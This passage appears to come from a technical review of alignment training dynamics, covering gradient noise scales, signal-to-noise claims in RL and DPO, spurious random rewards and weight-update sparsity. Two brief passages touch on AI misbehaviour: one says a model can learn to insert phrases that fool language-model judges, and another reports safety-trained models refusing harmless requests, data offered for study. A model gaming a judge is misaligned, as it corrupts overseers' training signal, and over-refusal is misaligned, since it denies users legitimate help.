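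This hardly matters under SGD, where those 99 weights contribute 1% of the possible progress. Under sign descent, which Adam resembles, they contribute half. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, derive a noise scale for sign descent:

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (|G₁| + |G₂| + …)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of single-example gradients for each weight. In the example, this noise scale is about 2,500, or 25 times the simple noise scale.

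Naganuma and colleagues used both versions to adjust the batch size while training a 160-million-parameter language model, with ten seeds per setting. With plain sign descent, the validation loss was 3.840 for the new version and 3.891 for the simple one. The difference was much smaller with AdamW, at 3.303 and 3.313. On a 1-billion-parameter model, AdamW with the new version reached a loss of 2.802, worse than the 2.770 it reached with a fixed batch size. Naganuma and colleagues say that accounting for AdamW's running averages remains an open problem.

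Those averages also reduce the noise that reaches the weights. With a decay rate of 0.9 and a steady true gradient, Adam's running average of the gradient has about one-nineteenth the noise variance of a single batch's gradient. In the earlier example with batches of 8, noise would make up about 13% of the average's squared length, compared with 74% for a single batch. The noise share of an Adam step therefore can't be read from the noise share of a logged norm. McCandlish and colleagues also tried rescaling gradients as Adam does before computing the noise scale, with mixed results.

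The best learning rate also behaves differently under Adam than under SGD. In the SGD theory, it rises in proportion to the batch size and levels off near the noise scale. Zhou, Huang and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis of Adam in which it rises with the square root of the batch size, peaks at the noise scale and then falls. The language models in *OpenGNS* fit this fairly well, since their best rate peaked at batches of about 0.5 to 1 million tokens, close to their final noise scale. But the square-root rule isn't exact. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that scaling the learning rate this way left visible changes in the loss curve when the batch size increased later in training.

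Uneven curvature would limit the theory under any optimizer. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) pre-trained a language model with Muon, an optimizer that converts each weight matrix's averaged gradient into a nearly orthogonal matrix and uses that as the update. Increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training raised the loss relative to a run that kept the small batch. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions with the sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million, and used large-batch updates everywhere else. This removed 35–59.5% of the gap in loss over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. A noise scale averaged over all 85 million directions could easily fail to reflect the few that matter most.

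### What the noise scale can support

If the measured noise scale is N, then at that point in training and with those settings, gradients from batches much smaller than N are mostly noise, and batches much larger than N add little precision. For SGD with a well-tuned learning rate, N also roughly estimates the largest useful batch size. For AdamW, it is a starting point for a search over batch sizes. If a new alignment method has a lower noise scale at the same loss, with both methods well tuned, the gradients from its examples point in more similar directions.

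The gradient noise scale doesn't measure whether the direction that examples agree on is good. At the first step of DPO, every pair has a margin of zero and the same weight, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair reverses each gradient. The variances and the length of the average gradient stay the same, so training a model to refuse harmful requests would begin with the same noise scale as training it to comply with them.

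The derivation also doesn't cover performance on new data, as McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge, because it concerns only how fast the training loss falls. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, a larger batch estimates the gradient toward longer answers more precisely. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A network that predicts scores can lower the noise scale, but poor predictions can also turn the average gradient away from the right direction, and larger batches can't correct that.

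## Signal-to-noise arguments in preference and reinforcement learning

Papers on alignment training often say that a method works because its gradient has more signal or less noise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* of a batch gradient is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. For B independent examples, the ratio equals B/N, where N is the gradient noise scale. Most of these papers derive a formula for the signal or the noise and report benchmark scores, but don't measure the ratio.

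### Reward variance within a prompt

Reinforcement learning can learn from a prompt only if the model's responses to it earn different rewards. Suppose a model gives a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, with probability p, and otherwise gives a wrong answer, which earns 0. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the correct answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.01. In supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer, the corresponding derivative is 1 − p, which grows as p falls and is 0.99 when p is 0.01.

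Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version. For any prompt, the gradient of the average reward has length at most

6·L·γ·s^(2/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, L is the maximum response length, and γ measures how much the logits can change when the weights change. The gradient is the average of (r − V)·∇log p(y|x), where V is the average reward. If nearly every response scores close to V, the gradient must be small, even if all the responses are bad. Adam doesn't solve this because it can't rebalance the prompts within a batch.

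Razin, Zhou and colleagues found the effect when they trained small language models on seven text-generation datasets. In NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. They point out that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. A model that gives only bad answers to a prompt may also fail to improve because it never samples a good one.

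They removed that problem by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each classifier to give almost no probability, on some examples, to the label that would later be rewarded. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. This is strong evidence that small gradients can stall learning by themselves, although the classifiers were far simpler than a language model.

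### What an upper bound leaves open

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gradient's size, so it can show when a gradient must be small but never that it is large. Suppose a model has 10,000 equally likely responses, each with its own logit, and half score 1 and half score 0. The reward variance is 0.25, the same as with two equally likely responses, but the gradient with respect to the logits has length 0.005 instead of 0.354.

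Reward variance also differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, although papers sometimes call both "variance". Reward variance limits the signal, while the variance of the gradient estimate is the noise. In the two-answer example with p at 0.01, 99 of every 100 samples contribute 0.0001 to the gradient estimate and the other contributes 0.98. The signal-to-noise ratio of one sample is about 0.01, so the signal matches the noise only after roughly 100 samples.

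*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the earlier theorem to reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a perfectly accurate reward model can give nearly equal scores to all the responses the model being trained is likely to produce.

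They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model in place of human judgment as the ground truth. In the most informative comparison, they compressed the differences between the ground-truth scores without changing any rankings. This lowered the reward variance from 0.256 to 0.111 and left accuracy at 100%. Training with the compressed scores raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models whose variance was 0.31 to 0.63. Because the rankings stayed the same, the compression comes close to changing only the variance.

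Across only about half a dozen reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the rise in the ground-truth reward. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the ground-truth reward, because it was inaccurate.

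### Preference variance in DPO

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to DPO. Their measure, PVar, is the variance of the probability of preferring one response to another, over pairs of responses that the model samples for a prompt. It is zero when every pair is a toss-up and can't exceed 0.25. They expect low PVar for a prompt like "Are you an AI assistant?", because the answers hardly differ. Their main theorem limits the length of a prompt's DPO gradient to

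8·β·L·γ·PVar^(1/3)

The theorem's claim that the gradient vanishes as PVar goes to zero can't be true for ordinary labeled data. The theorem computes PVar from the implicit reward, which is zero for every response at the first step of DPO, so PVar is zero too. But the gradient for a labeled pair at that step is −(β/2)(g_w − g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and this doesn't average to zero if the labels carry information. The claim would hold if the labels were drawn from the model's own current preferences, because the gradients for the two possible labels would then cancel on average.

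A similar statement about the annotators' preferences does hold at the first step. If annotators prefer response i to response j with probability a, the expected gradient is −β times the average of (a − ½)(g_i − g_j). When annotators are indifferent between all the responses to a prompt, the expected gradient is zero, but each labeled pair still produces a gradient of the usual size, so the prompt adds only noise.

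In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate PVar from the scores of a separate reward model, which is closer to this second quantity. Their theorem for that version adds error terms to PVar, one of which is twice the largest gap between the implicit reward and the reward model's score. At the first step, a single response with a score of 1 makes this term at least 2, which is much larger than PVar can be.

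The data-selection experiment doesn't depend on either theorem. Training on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, with their original labels, gave better results than training on the whole dataset. In other experiments, high-PVar prompts outperformed randomly chosen and low-PVar ones, and selecting prompts by PVar still worked when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters.

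This supports using PVar to choose data, but it doesn't show that gradient size is why it works. Prompts with high PVar may also differ in topic, and their labels may be more reliable because the better response is easier to recognize. AdamW would also cancel most of an overall difference in gradient size between separate runs. Comparing high- and low-PVar prompts with similar topics and equally reliable labels would be a better test.

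### Where the noise in GRPO comes from

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which partly offsets low reward variance. In the two-answer example, this changes the gradient from p(1 − p) to roughly √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with p at 0.01 then contributes 20% as much as one with p at 0.5, instead of 4%. But GRPO estimates both the average reward and the standard deviation from a few responses, which adds noise.

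Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, compare GRPO with their method, SPO. SPO samples one response per prompt and subtracts a running estimate of the model's success rate on that prompt from the response's reward. They approximate the ratio of GRPO's variance to SPO's as the product of three factors. The table gives the value of each factor for groups of G = 8 responses, assuming SPO's running estimate is exact.

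| Source of extra variance | Factor | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated from a small group | 1 + 1/G | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Groups whose rewards all agree | 1/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| Standard deviation estimated from a small group | 1 + ψ | no value given | no value given |

For p = 0.9, the first two factors multiply to about 1.97, the figure Xu and Ding report. If the running estimate has an effective memory of eight responses, the low end of their settings, the product is 1.78.

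The factor for tied groups probably overstates the problem, because a tied group adds neither signal nor noise. If a program compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the gradient estimate is correct on average, even with tied groups included. If correct and incorrect responses also have log-probability gradients of similar length, the estimate's variance is only about 1/(G − 1) higher than with an exact baseline, or 14% for eight responses, on both easy and hard prompts. SPO also gets little signal from easy prompts, since a correct answer at p = 0.9 has an advantage of only 0.1 before normalization.

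In their GRPO run on math problems, the share of responses in tied groups rose from about 60% to over 80%, which wasted computing time. They also report that GRPO's advantages varied more than the raw rewards, but they left tied groups out of this measurement. For p = 0.9 and eight responses, the raw rewards have a variance of 0.09. The differences from the group average have a variance of 0.079 over all groups and 0.138 over the groups that aren't tied. Leaving out the ties is therefore enough to make GRPO look noisier than using no baseline.

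SPO's advantage on benchmarks depends on the measure. On five math competitions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SPO scored 63.8% by majority vote over 32 answers, against 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers, which both methods optimize, was 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. The methods also differed in how they used prompts. Each SPO batch contained 2,048 different prompts, while each GRPO batch contained 256 prompts used eight times each, and SPO sampled prompts of uncertain difficulty more often. Removing the running estimate that SPO uses as its baseline severely reduced accuracy. This shows that SPO needs a baseline, but not that a less noisy baseline explains its lead over GRPO.

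In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a variance formula to choose between existing methods for training models on long conversations. They prefer PPO to GRPO because GRPO's group average doesn't account for how the conversation has gone so far. Their formula shows that this adds a variance term that is never negative. But the formula assumes that PPO's value network predicts future rewards exactly, and a real network's errors could outweigh the benefit of removing that term.

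### Larger batches in reinforcement learning

The simplest way to reduce gradient noise is to use a larger batch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with GRPO. They used 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch, with eight responses each, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Plotted against the number of responses used, accuracy followed nearly the same curve for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts but departed from it at 2,048 and 4,096.

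A control run doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts but kept the learning rate fixed. It needed 67% more responses than the smaller batch to reach the same accuracy, though the true figure could be as low as 50% because accuracy was evaluated only at intervals. The run with the higher learning rate needed 0% to 33% more. Halving the variance of the gradient therefore slowed learning per response unless the learning rate also rose. With the learning rate retuned, larger batches cut training time by up to 29%, because the hardware generates responses more efficiently in bulk.

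Li and colleagues also use the logged gradient norm as an "indirect proxy" for gradient variance. If a gradient were all noise, its norm would be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, which is a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope from 64 to 1,024 prompts was −0.468, so the norm fell by a factor of about 3.7 across runs that learned equally well per response.

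Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, the gradient norm fell to 0.823 of its value, whereas pure noise would have fallen to 0.707. If the true gradient and the variance were the same in both runs, noise made up about 65% of the squared norm at 2,048 prompts and 48% at 4,096. This estimate is rough because the two runs had different learning rates and had reached different weights.

They also compared groups of 8 and 16 responses while keeping the total number of responses fixed. The learning curves and gradient norms were similar, which suggests that the extra noise from groups of 8 is modest. But their program discarded tied groups and favored prompts that the model solved about half the time, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much ties harm training.

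### A safety method based on a signal-to-noise heuristic

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the signal-to-noise ratio to explain why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. They argue that models learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a request contains a word like "exploit" or arrives in the standard chat format. In their account, the gradient for a shortcut has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the gradient for the user's intent, so the model learns the shortcut first, and the error disappears before the model learns to judge intent.

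The analysis uses a linear model with separate weights for the shortcut and intent. It assumes that the shortcut feature hardly varies, intent varies a lot, and the two are uncorrelated. It also treats the prediction error as independent of intent, which removes the association the model is supposed to learn.

Suppose, for example, that intent is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones, with equal numbers of each. The model should output +1 to refuse and −1 to help, and it starts at 0 with a squared-error loss. Every example then pushes the intent weight in the same direction by the same amount, so the gradient for that weight has no noise. The shortcut is present in every request, so the pushes on its weight cancel. The heuristic predicts the opposite because it computes the signal for intent from the average value of intent, which is zero here.

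The heuristic fits better when nearly all the training requests are harmful. But a model can then reach zero loss by refusing everything, so explaining why it always refuses doesn't require a signal-to-noise argument.

The method has two main parts. One adds benign requests that contain the words that most influence refusals, and the other trains the model to give the same safe answer when it can't attend to the chat format. Liu and colleagues removed each part in turn on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The table shows the average refusal rate on harmless requests and the drop in successful defense, in percentage points, when the chat format is missing.

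| Training | Refusals of harmless requests | Drop without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| Full method | 31.0% | 3.6 |
| Without the added benign requests | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| Without the consistency training | 28.7% | 12.9 |

Each part affects the problem it was built for and barely helps with the other, which is good causal evidence about behavior. Another test used 150 harmful requests and 150 benign ones that contained the same sensitive words. The GRPO model defended against 98.7% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.7% of the benign ones. The full method defended against 98.0% of the harmful requests and refused 32.7% of the benign ones. This test somewhat favors the full method, because the benign requests came from the same procedure as its training data.

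Adding benign requests mattered more than choosing the right words for them. In supervised fine-tuning, benign requests built around randomly chosen words lowered refusals of harmless requests from 48.7% to 35.3%, and those built around the most influential words lowered them to 28.0%. But the random words weakened defense against harmful requests more than the influential words did.

None of these tests measures a gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Liu and colleagues track the policy-gradient loss during training, which shrinks as rewards approach their maximum. But the value of a GRPO loss is a poor indicator of the size of its gradient. The gradient should also shrink as rewards approach their maximum, whether or not the model relies on shortcuts, because more groups have tied rewards.

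### Precise gradients toward the wrong goal

Like the noise scale, the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show whether the training objective is right. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out what happens when an automatic checker makes random mistakes. Suppose it accepts wrong answers at rate u and rejects correct ones at rate v. Before GRPO's normalization, the expected training signal is then the correct signal multiplied by

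1 − u − v

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the expected signal keeps its direction and 70% of its size. When both rates are 0.5, the reward is a coin toss, so the expected signal is zero. If both rates were 0.8, the expected signal would be multiplied by −0.6, and training would favor wrong answers.

The formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are random given whether the answer is correct. Real checkers also make systematic mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues mention language-model judges that accept wrong answers because they contain phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." A model can learn to produce such phrases during training, and averaging over more responses doesn't remove the error.

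### Random rewards that raised math scores

A score can also rise when the reward carries no signal. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, trained models on math problems with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

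Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which can give those rewards a consistent effect when training makes several updates on the same responses. If clipping begins once a token's probability is 20% above or below its value at sampling, random pushes up and down cancel on average within that range. Outside it, clipping blocks pushes that would move the probability further away but allows pushes back. A token that starts with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities can't exceed 1. It can leave the range only by falling, so clipping can only give it a net push upward. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

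Other researchers replied that the model had probably seen the test. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination explains why the model already had the answers, but not why random updates led it to produce them, so both accounts could be partly right. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

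*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens. The paper also argues that its training data doesn't overlap with the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses contamination of the training problems, but a model could still have memorized the test problems.

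*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards while varying the prompts and the starting model. One experiment replaced the math problems with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem, and this held for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In another experiment, two starting models received identical responses and identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. None of these rewards contained information about correctness, so the differences must have come from the prompts and from what the models had already learned.

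## Counting which weights change

*Update sparsity* is the share of a model's weights that are unchanged after training, by a stated test of equality. Several papers use it to explain why reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. However, update sparsity also depends on the number format, the learning rate and the optimizer.

### The first counts

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares publicly released models before and after training. It uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, to cover PPO, GRPO and PRIME and preference methods such as DPO, KTO and SimPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after training with these methods. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning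 left 6–15% unchanged.

They argue that training changes few weights when it uses responses the model was already likely to produce. Even supervised fine-tuning left 91.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged when it used the model's own correct answers. DPO on less familiar responses left only about 7% unchanged. GRPO left 69.8% unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made little difference.

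These results show that the type of loss doesn't determine how many weights change, since supervised training can change few and DPO can change many. The evidence that familiar data causes sparse updates is weaker, because some of the comparisons use released models, which can also differ in learning rate and length of training.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, freezing every weight that had ended the original run unchanged. The new DPO model matched the original on 94.0% of its weights and the new PRIME model on 90.5%, and the new models scored about two points higher on average. The researchers conclude that the frozen weights play little role in training, but freezing them should change little anyway, because they were chosen for having ended where they started. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show whether this set is special.

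### Exact equality and tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix also gives counts for smaller tolerances, the smallest of which is close to an exact comparison.

| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
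| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |

For the KTO model, the larger tolerance reduces the share of changed weights from 28% to 4%. DeepSeekMath has more unchanged weights than Math-Shepherd under the nearly exact tolerance but fewer under the larger one.

A fixed tolerance ignores the size of the weight. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still counts as unchanged. The paper instead uses a relative tolerance of 0.1%. For weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training, this is equivalent to testing for exact equality. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% unchanged.

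Zhu and colleagues note that these levels are lower than the earlier ones and call for format-aware tests. The choice of test can't explain the whole difference, because the nearly exact counts from the earlier study range from 50% to 88%. The lowest new figures, 36% and 38%, come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through unusually long reinforcement learning, which gave its weights more time to change.

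### How bfloat16 hides small updates

A bfloat16 number has only seven fraction bits, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, and the gaps are wider for larger numbers. An update to a weight w usually has to be at least about |w|/256, roughly half a gap, to change the stored value, because rounding discards smaller updates.

For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is 0.02/256, or about 0.000078. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so at a learning rate of 0.000003 the update is about 26 times too small. The exact gap between stored values near 0.02 is 0.000122, so a weight that starts at one of those values must move half that distance, 0.000061, to round to the next. That is the combined size of about 20 steps in the same direction. With Adam's common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, even the largest possible step,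 about ten times the learning rate, would be too small.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of gradient entries were nonzero, but about 99% of the weights were unchanged after rounding. In the original models, around 95–98% of weights were large enough for rounding to hide a typical update, so this size threshold predicts most of the observed sparsity.

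Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted changes in several number formats during a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit (float16) | 2.4% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The two 16-bit formats give different counts because float16 uses three more bits for a number's digits.

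The count also depends on the learning rate. As Miahi and Belilovsky gradually raised the rate from zero over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It recovered after the rate stopped rising. In separate runs, higher rates changed more weights. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a higher rate removed most of the sparsity.

Both papers also cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity. According to Zhu and colleagues, this did not improve task performance. Together, these interventions are strong evidence that rounding and small steps produce most of the apparent sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky note that supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, and the interventions suggest that this is another reason it changes more weights.

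### One step and a whole run

The 99% figure describes a single step, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights before and after entire runs. Whether small updates can add up over a run depends on how the program stores the weights. If it keeps them only in bfloat16, any update too small to change the stored value is lost. The program usually keeps a 32-bit master copy, which the optimizer updates, and rounds it to bfloat16 for the model's computations. Small updates can then accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes.

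With a master copy, the weight of 0.02 would cross the threshold after about 26 steps in one direction. If each step went up or down at random, the weight's typical distance from its starting value would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so crossing would take about 26² (roughly 680) steps. A 400-step run could therefore leave many such weights unchanged, even if every gradient was nonzero. The number of weights that change over a run depends partly on how consistently the gradients push each weight in one direction, as well as on the learning rate, the size of the weight and the number of steps.

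Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of weights were unchanged over 8 steps and more than 97% over 32. With a 32-bit master copy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still had more than 99.4% of its weights unchanged per step. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't explain the sparsity, because their training software also keeps its optimizer values in 32-bit precision. But the master-copy result shows that rounding can explain the number of unchanged weights in one step. Zhu and colleagues' argument is stronger for a whole run, where something must determine which weights move consistently enough to cross the rounding threshold.

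### Does the pretrained model determine where changes appear?

Zhu and colleagues propose a three-part explanation. First, each reinforcement learning step keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, which limits the size of the update. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from each weight matrix's dominant directions, which have the largest effect on its output. Third, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes.

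The main evidence for the second part is where the changes appear. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and methods. In one of the attention matrices, the positions that changed in both models of a typical pair made up 58% of those that changed in either, compared with 43% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated or reordered the attention weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs. They then trained this model and compared it with an ordinary run. The overlap in changed positions fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates.

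The experiment rules out the idea that training favors fixed positions in a matrix regardless of their values. But after the rotation, a given position no longer holds the same weight, so on almost any account in which the weights matter, the changed positions should overlap less with those from an ordinary run. Rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights, and small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. A sharper test would compare two runs that both start from the rotated model, measuring their overlap against a chance level that accounts for weight size.

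### From Adam's internal values to an optimizer swap

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and coauthors asked whether reinforcement learning needs Adam. They first measured two diagnostics at step 50 of training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The standard deviation of Adam's denominators, √v̂, was 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning. The paper infers that separate step sizes for each weight matter less in reinforcement learning. However, the standard deviation measures absolute spread. It would also shrink 22-fold if every gradient did, with little effect on Adam's steps. The paper's appendix shows that the learning rate divided by the denominator ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across weights during reinforcement learning, so the relative differences were still very large.

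The other diagnostic was the cosine similarity between the current gradient and Adam's running average of earlier ones. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that old gradients become misleading as the model and its responses change. But a gradient that is mostly sampling noise would also have a similarity near zero, and averaging helps reduce such noise.

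Neither diagnostic is strong evidence against Adam, but the paper also tests the idea directly by changing the optimizer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, trained on math problems with GRPO. RMSProp is roughly Adam without momentum. The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
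| Rescales each weight's step | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses momentum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Score, shorter answers | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Score, longer answers | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Weights changed | 8.7% | 13.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

SGD matched AdamW while changing far fewer weights. Across three models and both answer lengths, its average score was between 1.4 points lower and 2.6 points higher than AdamW's. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without Adam in this setting, but weaker evidence that SGD is better. The paper tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B but used a single rate for AdamW throughout, so SGD's 8.7-point lead on programming problems could come partly from an untuned baseline.

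The swap also shows that the count depends on whether the optimizer rescales each weight's step. The two optimizers that do changed about a thousand times as many weights as the two that don't, with or without momentum. The paper suggests that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide, and a rough calculation supports this. The reported range implies that most of Adam's denominators, and so the typical gradients, were between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. With SGD's learning rate of 0.1, a typical step is then 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. A weight of 0.02 would need about 800 to 8,000 such steps in the same direction to reach the threshold of |w|/256, but the runs lasted only about 270 steps.

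The 0.01% figure again counts only weights that moved by more than 0.00001. SGD's steps are so small that the stored values of many small weights could have changed by less than that. The share of weights that changed at all may therefore be higher, and the count doesn't show that 0.01% of the weights account for the whole improvement. A direct test would be to restore all the other weights to their original values and check whether the scores stay the same.

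### A theory of sparsity in DPO

Rounding applies to any training method. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the structure of the problem also makes DPO's updates sparse. They assume that each pair's margin changes linearly with the weights, which makes the total update a weighted sum over pairs of β(g_w − g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities.

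This sum could be sparse in two ways. First, a pair contributes less once its margin is large, so a few difficult pairs may come to dominate the sum. Second, the two responses in a pair often share words, and the gradients for those shared words partly cancel. Sasaki and Sato assume that this cancellation leaves most entries of each pair's gradient at zero, and then prove that the final update is a sparse combination of sparse vectors.

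They found some support for both steps. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the 10% of pairs with the largest contributions supplied 44% and 52% of the total weight after three passes through the data. Across five models, 91–95% of the entries in a typical pair's DPO vector were near zero, compared with 4–20% in supervised fine-tuning. But the DPO vector is multiplied by β, which is usually well below 1, so a fixed cutoff would count more of its entries as near zero even without cancellation.

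There are several problems with using this theory to explain the counts of changed weights:

- After one pass, the top 10% of pairs supplied only 11–12% of the total, so the contributions were still nearly equal. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 63% of weights were unchanged in DPO runs of one pass.
- The proof limits the number of changed weights to the number of dominant pairs times the number of nonzero entries per pair. If each pair affects 7.5% of the weights, 14 pairs are enough to allow a change in every weight.
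- The theory follows plain gradient descent. Under Adam, an entry near zero in the gradient can still lead to a visible change.
- DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged when the responses were unfamiliar, so its loss doesn't guarantee sparsity.

Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail during training and that cancellation depends on how much text the responses share. Running DPO in 32-bit precision, once on pairs with many shared words and once on pairs with few, could distinguish their explanation from rounding. If rounding is the main reason weights stay unchanged, nearly all weights should change in both runs.

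### What the counts support

The per-step counts are useful for reducing the data sent between computers during training, and this use needs only a correct description of what changed. Reinforcement learning systems often train a model on one set of machines and generate responses on another, so they have to copy the new weights across repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the bfloat16 values that had changed, which cut this traffic more than a hundredfold and reproduced the weights exactly.

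Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly all layers and matrices, so the counts don't show that learning is localized in a particular part of the network. The matrices of changes also had nearly full rank, so they can't be reduced to a few directions. But sparse changes can easily have full rank. If only the diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix change, the change has full rank even though 99.9% of the entries stay the same. The overlap between runs shows that some weights change more often than others, though weight size may explain much of it.

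Sasaki and Sato offer more direct evidence that DPO keeps different tasks apart. In GPT-2 models, they compared the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients for each of two preference tasks. The weights common to both tasks made up 11–25% of the combined set under DPO and 49–68% under supervised fine-tuning. When they added the weight changes from two tasks, performance fell less with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. These results support a claim about interference between tasks in small models, but they come from comparing gradients and testing merged models, not from counting changed weights.

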